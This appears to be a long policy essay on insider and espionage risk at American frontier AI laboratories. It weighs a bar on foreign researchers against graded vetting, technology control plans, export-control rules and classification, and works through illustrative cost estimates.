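To distill a model, a rival needs only customer accounts to collect the model's answers. The Next Web reported that on September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters reported in November that one US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

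A rule about employees does not stop distillation, because the people querying the model work for someone else. A ban on all foreign users, like the June order, would apply to them, but a company could evade it by using accounts in other people's names. The model's answers would show the company only how the model behaves. An insider could supply the training code, the failed experiments and the reasons behind design choices, which the answers don't reveal.

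### The argument for a bar

Supporters of a bar can accept that it would leave several routes open and still think it worthwhile, because in the worst case one insider with the right files might carry off years of work by thousands of people. Ding's trial ended nearly two years after his arrest, and a conviction can't recover what has already been taken. A rule that keeps someone away from the files could prevent the loss, though it may not always work.

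The know-how an insider takes may also be more useful to a country that is short of chips. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown, told GZERO Media that export controls encourage China to "find other ways to get what they need", and that its two big deficits were chips and algorithms. A secret method that halved the computing power needed for training would in effect double such a country's supply of chips. The Corson panel found no documented case of open scientific communication directly causing the United States to lose critical technology in the Soviet era, but it looked mainly at universities that published almost everything.

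Even a temporary advantage might matter, as John McCarthy argued about robotics in 1982. AI companies release new models within months of one another, and a laboratory with a six-month lead could use its best model to speed up work on the next. A leak that cut that lead to three months could do harm even if the effect were temporary.

Foreign governments may also have more to offer their own citizens, or to threaten them with. The contacts alleged in Alfozan's case illustrate the pressure and help that worry officials, even if he turns out to have passed nothing on. Amy Zegart, a Stanford professor who studies intelligence, expects more such cases because AI companies have become so important. After the arrest, the investor Shaun Maguire accused Silicon Valley of "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft". He and Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, argued that the industry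 should focus on hiring US citizens.

This argument is stronger for some foreign staff than for others. A Canadian engineer and an engineer whose parents live in Tehran are both foreign persons, but few people would say they are equally exposed to pressure. A naturalised American with parents in Tehran may be as exposed as the second engineer, but a bar would not apply to him.

### Recruits with American passports

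Foreign intelligence services can recruit people who are not foreign persons. In 2025 the Justice Department charged two people, Chen and Lai, with acting as agents of the Chinese government, alleging among other things that they helped with efforts to recruit people inside the US military. American service members are normally citizens or green card holders, so a foreign-person test would let nearly all of them through.

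Money alone can also motivate people, without any intelligence service being involved. Four people, including two US citizens, were charged in November 2025 over a conspiracy to export advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The case involved chips rather than know-how, but it is a reminder that citizenship doesn't determine a person's interests. John Reece Roth's contract barred foreign nationals from the project, but he let a Chinese student work on it and carried reports to China himself.

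A bar would still have some use. A foreign government that could no longer place or recruit its own citizens in a laboratory would have to recruit an American, which is probably harder and riskier. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can estimate well how much difference this would make.

### Where excluded researchers go

China is trying to recruit the people a bar would exclude. Just Security notes that Beijing recruits through programmes such as Qiming, and that it has also sought leading international researchers with no ties to China. Xi Jinping has set a national goal of gaining a competitive advantage in talent by 2035. A bar would make China's offers more attractive without China having to improve them. The Saudi royal allegedly made a similar pitch to Alfozan in May, writing that "Saudi needs you more" than the United States does.

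Soon after the arrest, OpenAI employees discussed on the company's internal messaging system whether the Trump administration would press OpenAI not to hire foreign nationals. A foreign researcher with offers from London and Toronto might start considering them then, before any rule exists.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying access strengthens rivals more generally. They note that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download the day after the June order and promised borderless access. A Japanese laboratory advertised its own model as free of "the risk of export controls". They also think that years of chip controls may have pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper, open models that now attract customers around the world.

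The June examples are weaker than they look. Z.ai can't have built a model overnight, so the order changed at most the timing and advertising of the release. Customers' choice of a cheaper model is also little evidence of how researchers choose an employer. Their more relevant argument is that if most of the people who build American models came from abroad, as they believe, a rule that stops others from coming removes part of what the United States is trying to protect.

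### A rough calculation

An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, of whom 350 are foreign persons. Each US person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of committing a serious theft in any year, and each foreign person is ten times as likely to commit one. The laboratory should expect about 0.42 thefts a year, and a complete bar on foreign persons would prevent 0.35 of them, or about five-sixths. If the laboratory can't replace the people it loses, it gives up 1,000 person-years of research for each theft it prevents.

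If foreign persons are no more likely to steal than anyone else, the bar prevents only 0.035 thefts a year, and the work lost per theft prevented rises to 10,000 years. The case for a bar therefore depends heavily on how much more likely foreign staff are, as a group, to steal. A handful of prosecutions isn't enough to establish that, partly because investigators may look harder at foreigners.

We can also compare the bar's benefit and harm in months of lead over a rival. If each theft shortened the laboratory's lead by three months, then on the more alarming assumption the bar would prevent 0.35 thefts a year and save about one month of lead. A 9% slowdown from losing those 350 researchers would cancel that gain. Losing 35% of the research staff would probably slow the laboratory by more than 9%, though perhaps not in proportion, since computing power also limits progress. The answer would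 be different if a single theft could wipe out a lead of a year or more.

Both versions assume that foreign governments don't respond. If they recruited more Americans or hacked more, the bar would save less. The calculation also leaves out what the 350 researchers would do next. If even a few took their experience to a foreign rival, the bar would cause some of the losses that officials wanted it to prevent.

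## Graded vetting and classification as alternatives to a nationality bar

A bar on foreign persons would not have applied to Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room. He had a green card, as Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) reported in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*. Employers could instead vet people according to how much damage they could do in their jobs, whatever their nationality. Or the government could classify the most sensitive work and restrict it to people with security clearances.

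### Technology control plans

Companies and universities already limit access by task, using technology control plans. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements in a plan. At the company that makes civilian and military infrared cameras, they might work like this:

- Management commitment: a senior executive signs a statement that compliance comes before deadlines, and gives someone the authority to stop a project. BIS's *Export Compliance Guidelines* begin with this element, on the principle that compliance "flows from the top down".
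- Physical security: the military camera has its own locked laboratory, and visitors take a route that avoids it.
- Information security: the drawings are in an encrypted folder that only named people can open.
- Personnel screening: before adding a name, someone checks the person's immigration status and citizenships, and looks for them on the government's lists of restricted parties.
- Training: the project's staff learn what they can't discuss at lunch with the civilian team.
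- Self-evaluation: once or twice a year, someone compares the door and folder records with the list and looks for people who have left the project but kept their access.

The engineer, a former Chinese citizen, could then work on the civilian camera while the plan kept her away from the military one.

The Defense Department's training university, DSCU (2024), teaches technology control plans as part of information security. Universities write a separate plan for each project. According to Stony Brook University's *Technology Control Plans*, a project may need one when a sponsor supplies export-controlled information or the work takes place under an export licence. *Technology control plans best practices* recommends starting from a template and naming the people responsible, such as the export control officer and the lead researcher. It also notes that ITAR leaves the exact security measures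 largely open, so universities can protect similar data quite differently.

BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) require every deemed export application to include a plan explaining how the employer will keep the licensed technology from other foreign staff who have no licence for it. The employer must also report once a year whether the employee's visa or job has changed.

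A plan does not replace a licence, and it works only if people follow it. John Reece Roth's project had a rough version of such a plan, but the Chinese student it was meant to exclude still received the weekly reports.

### Khawam and Schnabel's proposal

In July 2026, Khawam and Schnabel proposed in Just Security that every frontier AI company whose foreign staff might reach controlled information should have such a plan. They would make the screening stricter as an employee's access became more dangerous, as the government already does for its own posts.

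Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and the government's lists. Those who query unreleased models, or who test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the strictest checks. For the most sensitive roles, Khawam and Schnabel suggest adapting the government's guidelines for security clearances, which consider foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. These employees would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the company would keep checking on them afterwards.

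The company would also log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, to deter misuse and to have records for the government if it had to report a violation.

The contacts review comes from section 126.18 of ITAR, which allows a foreign company with approved access to unclassified American defence technology to share it with employees of other nationalities. The current text, eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*, gives the company two main ways to qualify. It can rely on security clearances from its own government or screen employees for "substantive contacts" with countries under US arms restrictions. These include regular travel to the country, continuing contact with its nationals, a home or business relationships there, and a salary from there. Screened employees also sign a nondisclosure agreement, and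 the company keeps the records for five years. Under the State Department's original rule in the Federal Register (2011), the company had to make "an affirmative decision to allow access".

This exemption is for foreign employers. A British company could use it for a Dutch engineer, but an American AI company could not use it in place of a licence for its own Dutch engineer. For American companies, section 126.18 is only a model for vetting employees. Unless the State Department created a similar exemption for them, an American company might find nothing worrying about an employee and still break the law by showing him technical data without a licence.

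### Three jobs at an AI laboratory

Suppose a laboratory employs a Brazilian designer, a South Korean chemist and an American engineer.

The designer works on the company's phone app and uses only models that are already public. The company confirms her identity and immigration status and checks that she is not on a restricted list. It doesn't need to ask about her relatives or her travel unless she moves to a more sensitive team.

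The chemist tests whether an unreleased model could help someone make a nerve agent. When the company asks about his foreign contacts, he mentions that a university in Shanghai paid him to teach a summer course two years ago. The company might reasonably approve him if the payments have stopped and he agrees to report any new offer. But the review only estimates how likely he is to pass information on. If the model's output includes information that the company needs a licence to share with South Koreans, the company has still made an unlicensed export.

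An engineer who runs the servers that store a model's weights could copy them. If he is a US citizen, a deemed export check would not cover him. Khawam and Schnabel were writing about foreign staff, but their strictest tier makes little sense unless it also applies to him. The company would check his debts, outside work and foreign ties, and repeat the check for as long as he had the job. If it found that he owed a lot of money to a gambling site, it could move him to other servers or require a colleague to approve any copying.

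The middle tier may be much bigger than Khawam and Schnabel suggest. Engineers at AI companies often try out unreleased models in their ordinary work, and under this proposal all of them would need a contacts review. A basic check may be enough for most of a company's workforce, including its lawyers and salespeople, but probably not for most of its researchers.

### Chinese nationals and ITAR data

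Khawam and Schnabel concede that vetting won't solve every case. Commerce has licence exceptions for releasing certain technology to nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. A company would still need a licence for a Chinese researcher whose role involved controlled technology, though Khawam and Schnabel think a good control plan would limit this to a few roles.

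ITAR is harder to deal with because the State Department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals, and a company can't always tell beforehand which set of rules will cover a model's answer. Khawam and Schnabel therefore expect companies to keep some employees out of work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, including some of the chemist's tests. These employees could still use the models for other work.

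This is still a nationality bar, but much narrower than the June order. It depends on controlled answers being rare outside the weapons tests. If ordinary questions about drone navigation often produced technical data, the company would have trouble justifying Chinese employees' access to the model for other work.

### Discrimination by another name

A contacts review can easily turn into a nationality test. According to the eCFR, nationality does not "in and of itself" prohibit access. But continuing contact with a restricted country's nationals can count against an employee, and for some countries, including China, substantive contacts create a presumption that the employee might divert the technology. Read literally, this would include a Chinese engineer who phones her parents every Sunday. Learn Export Compliance's summary of the State Department's advice on the rule lists family contacts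 and frequent travel among the things to consider.

DDTC, the State Department office that administers ITAR, has called substantive contact a "discretionary standard", so a sensible employer can disregard the phone calls, but a nervous one can refuse nearly everyone from China. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export regulations to be amended*, the State Department has also proposed deleting the words about nationality, though it said it did not intend to change its approach to vetting. The words were still in the rule in June 2026.

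A company could reduce the risk of discrimination by asking everyone in a given role the same questions and recording the reason for each refusal. If it turned down a Chinese engineer because of her parents but approved an American with a paid post at a Chinese university, the records would be strong evidence of a double standard.

Employees also need to be able to report pressure from a foreign government without automatically losing their jobs. An engineer who tells her company that police in Wuhan have visited her brother gives it useful information, but if the company dismisses her, her colleagues won't report similar visits. Lyons (2026) argued in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* that Chinese researchers under such pressure should be able to report it and receive protection rather than prosecution. Lyons spent his career at the CIA and co-founded the 2430 Group,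 which helps companies and universities resist economic espionage.

### California law and secret findings

Most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California. If they pay an outside firm to investigate an employee or candidate, they must follow the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the investigation in writing, get the person's written permission and let the person request a copy of the report.

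Lyons told the senators that the law in effect prevents companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". This is somewhat overstated, since the law allows the check but makes it hard to keep the report secret. Secrecy matters a great deal if an informant saw the candidate meeting an intelligence officer, but hardly at all if the report lists business trips she already knows about. The duties that Khawam and Schnabel describe apply to reports from third parties, so companies might avoid some of them by using their own investigators, although other state privacy rules could still apply.

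Lyons wants Congress to override the California law so that technology companies can check employees for foreign influence. He would also require counterintelligence assessments for every federal contractor and grant recipient, including most research universities. Khawam and Schnabel suggest overriding only the procedural rules, and only for defined sensitive AI roles.

They also suggest that the government could withhold the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would protect informants, but an employee could lose her job because investigators had confused her with someone of the same name, and neither she nor the company could spot the mistake. The company would presumably still have to defend the decision if she sued.

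### Government help with vetting

The government has offered to help with vetting, at least in principle. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) instructed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. The deadline was October 3, 120 days after June 5. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, joint security exercises and threat intelligence.

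Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* describes the effort as voluntary. The memorandum does not require any agency to vet a company's employees or set aside money for it. It also does not specify what an agency may do with the information it collects about those employees.

There is no public sign that any agency has started vetting AI companies' staff. The NSA was to work through its AI Security Center, which it has since renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center. In November 2026 the center's web page mentioned partnerships with industry and good security practice, but no vetting service. An agency might be quietly helping particular companies, and would have good reasons not to advertise it.

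Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA's director also decides which systems count as "covered frontier models" for the government's voluntary testing before release. Some companies may therefore hesitate to accept the agency's help and give it files on their employees.

### What the companies do now

AI companies already limit access inside their offices and vet their staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation that relied partly on people familiar with the companies' plans. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching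 its own staff. It told the newspaper that it had strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risks.

These measures resemble parts of a technology control plan, but the published accounts don't explain what would make a company refuse someone access or whether nationality counts. Anthropic also warned investors that people had tried to get jobs there "under false identities", and that foreign states or competitors might pressure employees after they joined. A nationality test would not catch an applicant with a convincing fake American identity, and no check at hiring can detect pressure that begins later.

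### Classification

In a 1981 letter published by the National Academies, five university presidents called export rules on campuses "virtually unenforceable" and said they preferred using the Defense Department's classified facilities. But they expected classified research to be slower and less effective, and to miss the new directions that a steady supply of graduates would find.

The government would first need the power to classify AI companies' work. The existing presidential order covers only government information, so it could apply to the results of a weapons test that an agency commissioned, but probably not to a training method that a company developed with its own money. To classify the method, the government would need either a new law or an arrangement that gave it control of the information.

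If the government did classify the method, many of a laboratory's researchers would lose access to it. Under Executive Order 12968, clearances normally go only to US citizens. An agency can give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to a particular project, but only to information that the United States could release to that person's country. Investigators must also be able to check the past ten years of the person's life. These conditions would almost certainly exclude a Chinese researcher, though a British researcher might qualify.

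Under a clearance requirement, green card holders would also need special permission, although the deemed export rule treats them like Americans. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, of whom 350 are foreign persons and another 150 have green cards. The export rule would affect the 350, but a clearance requirement would exclude all 500 unless an agency made exceptions.

The clearance system treats naturalised citizens better than a test of birthplace would. A nominee told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) that, under the same order, the government does not discriminate by national origin when deciding on access to classified information. An American born in Tehran can get a clearance, though investigators will ask about her relatives there. If the government turns her down, the order gives her a written explanation, as far as national security allows, and a chance to appeal.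 Khawam and Schnabel suggest a private recommendation to the employer but do not mention an explanation or appeal for the researcher.

A laboratory could probably manage classification if the secret part were small. A cleared team could run certain weapons tests in a separate room, on a separate network, while everyone else continued as before. Classifying a training method would be much harder, because everyone who ran the training or fixed problems with it would need a clearance. If the method's inventor were Canadian, she could lose access to later work on her own idea.

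The NSA is considering a clearance requirement for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and may ask to see significant code-breaking results first, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* (2026), a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

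The proposed rule would apply to a task rather than a nationality, but it could still exclude most foreign cryptographers because they can't get a clearance. Reuters could not establish whether the rule would be a formal requirement or who would enforce it. The rule would also be difficult to apply when a model finds the weakness. An engineer without a clearance might ask an ordinary question about some code and read a sensitive answer before anyone realised it should be secret.

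### Cost, clarity and speed

Graded vetting is cheaper for a company with many foreign researchers, but classification can give clearer instructions.

| | Graded vetting | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Main costs | Investigators, logging and some licences | Secure rooms and networks, clearances, and the loss of most non-citizens from secret work |
| Clarity | The company must judge contacts and whether export rules apply | The government labels what is secret, if it can identify it in advance |
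| Speed | Basic checks can be quick, but licences can take months | Staff wait for clearances, and most non-citizens can't get one |

Some invented numbers illustrate how much work vetting takes. Suppose a basic check takes one hour, a contacts review ten hours and the strictest check 60 hours. In a laboratory of 1,000 researchers, 800 use unreleased models and need the contacts review, 20 others can move the weights and need the strictest check, and the remaining 180 need only the basic check. Vetting them all would take about 9,400 hours, or the work of about five people for a year. Giving all 1,000 the strictest check would take 60,000 hours, or more than 30 people for a year. Even that might be a smaller burden than losing several hundred researchers from the laboratory's most important projects.

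Classification is clearer only if officials publish the rules or at least tell the people who must follow them. The NSA has achieved some of the effects of classification through private requests that led to pauses in cryptography research. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compared this arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". A foreign researcher deciding whether to join an American laboratory can't learn from such requests which projects will be open to her.

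Clearances may become faster. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, June 2026) reported that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency was using AI to make small decisions in background checks and then bring them to a human. This would help an American engineer who is waiting to start work but do little for his Canadian colleague, who would usually have to become a citizen first, which normally takes at least five years after getting a green card.
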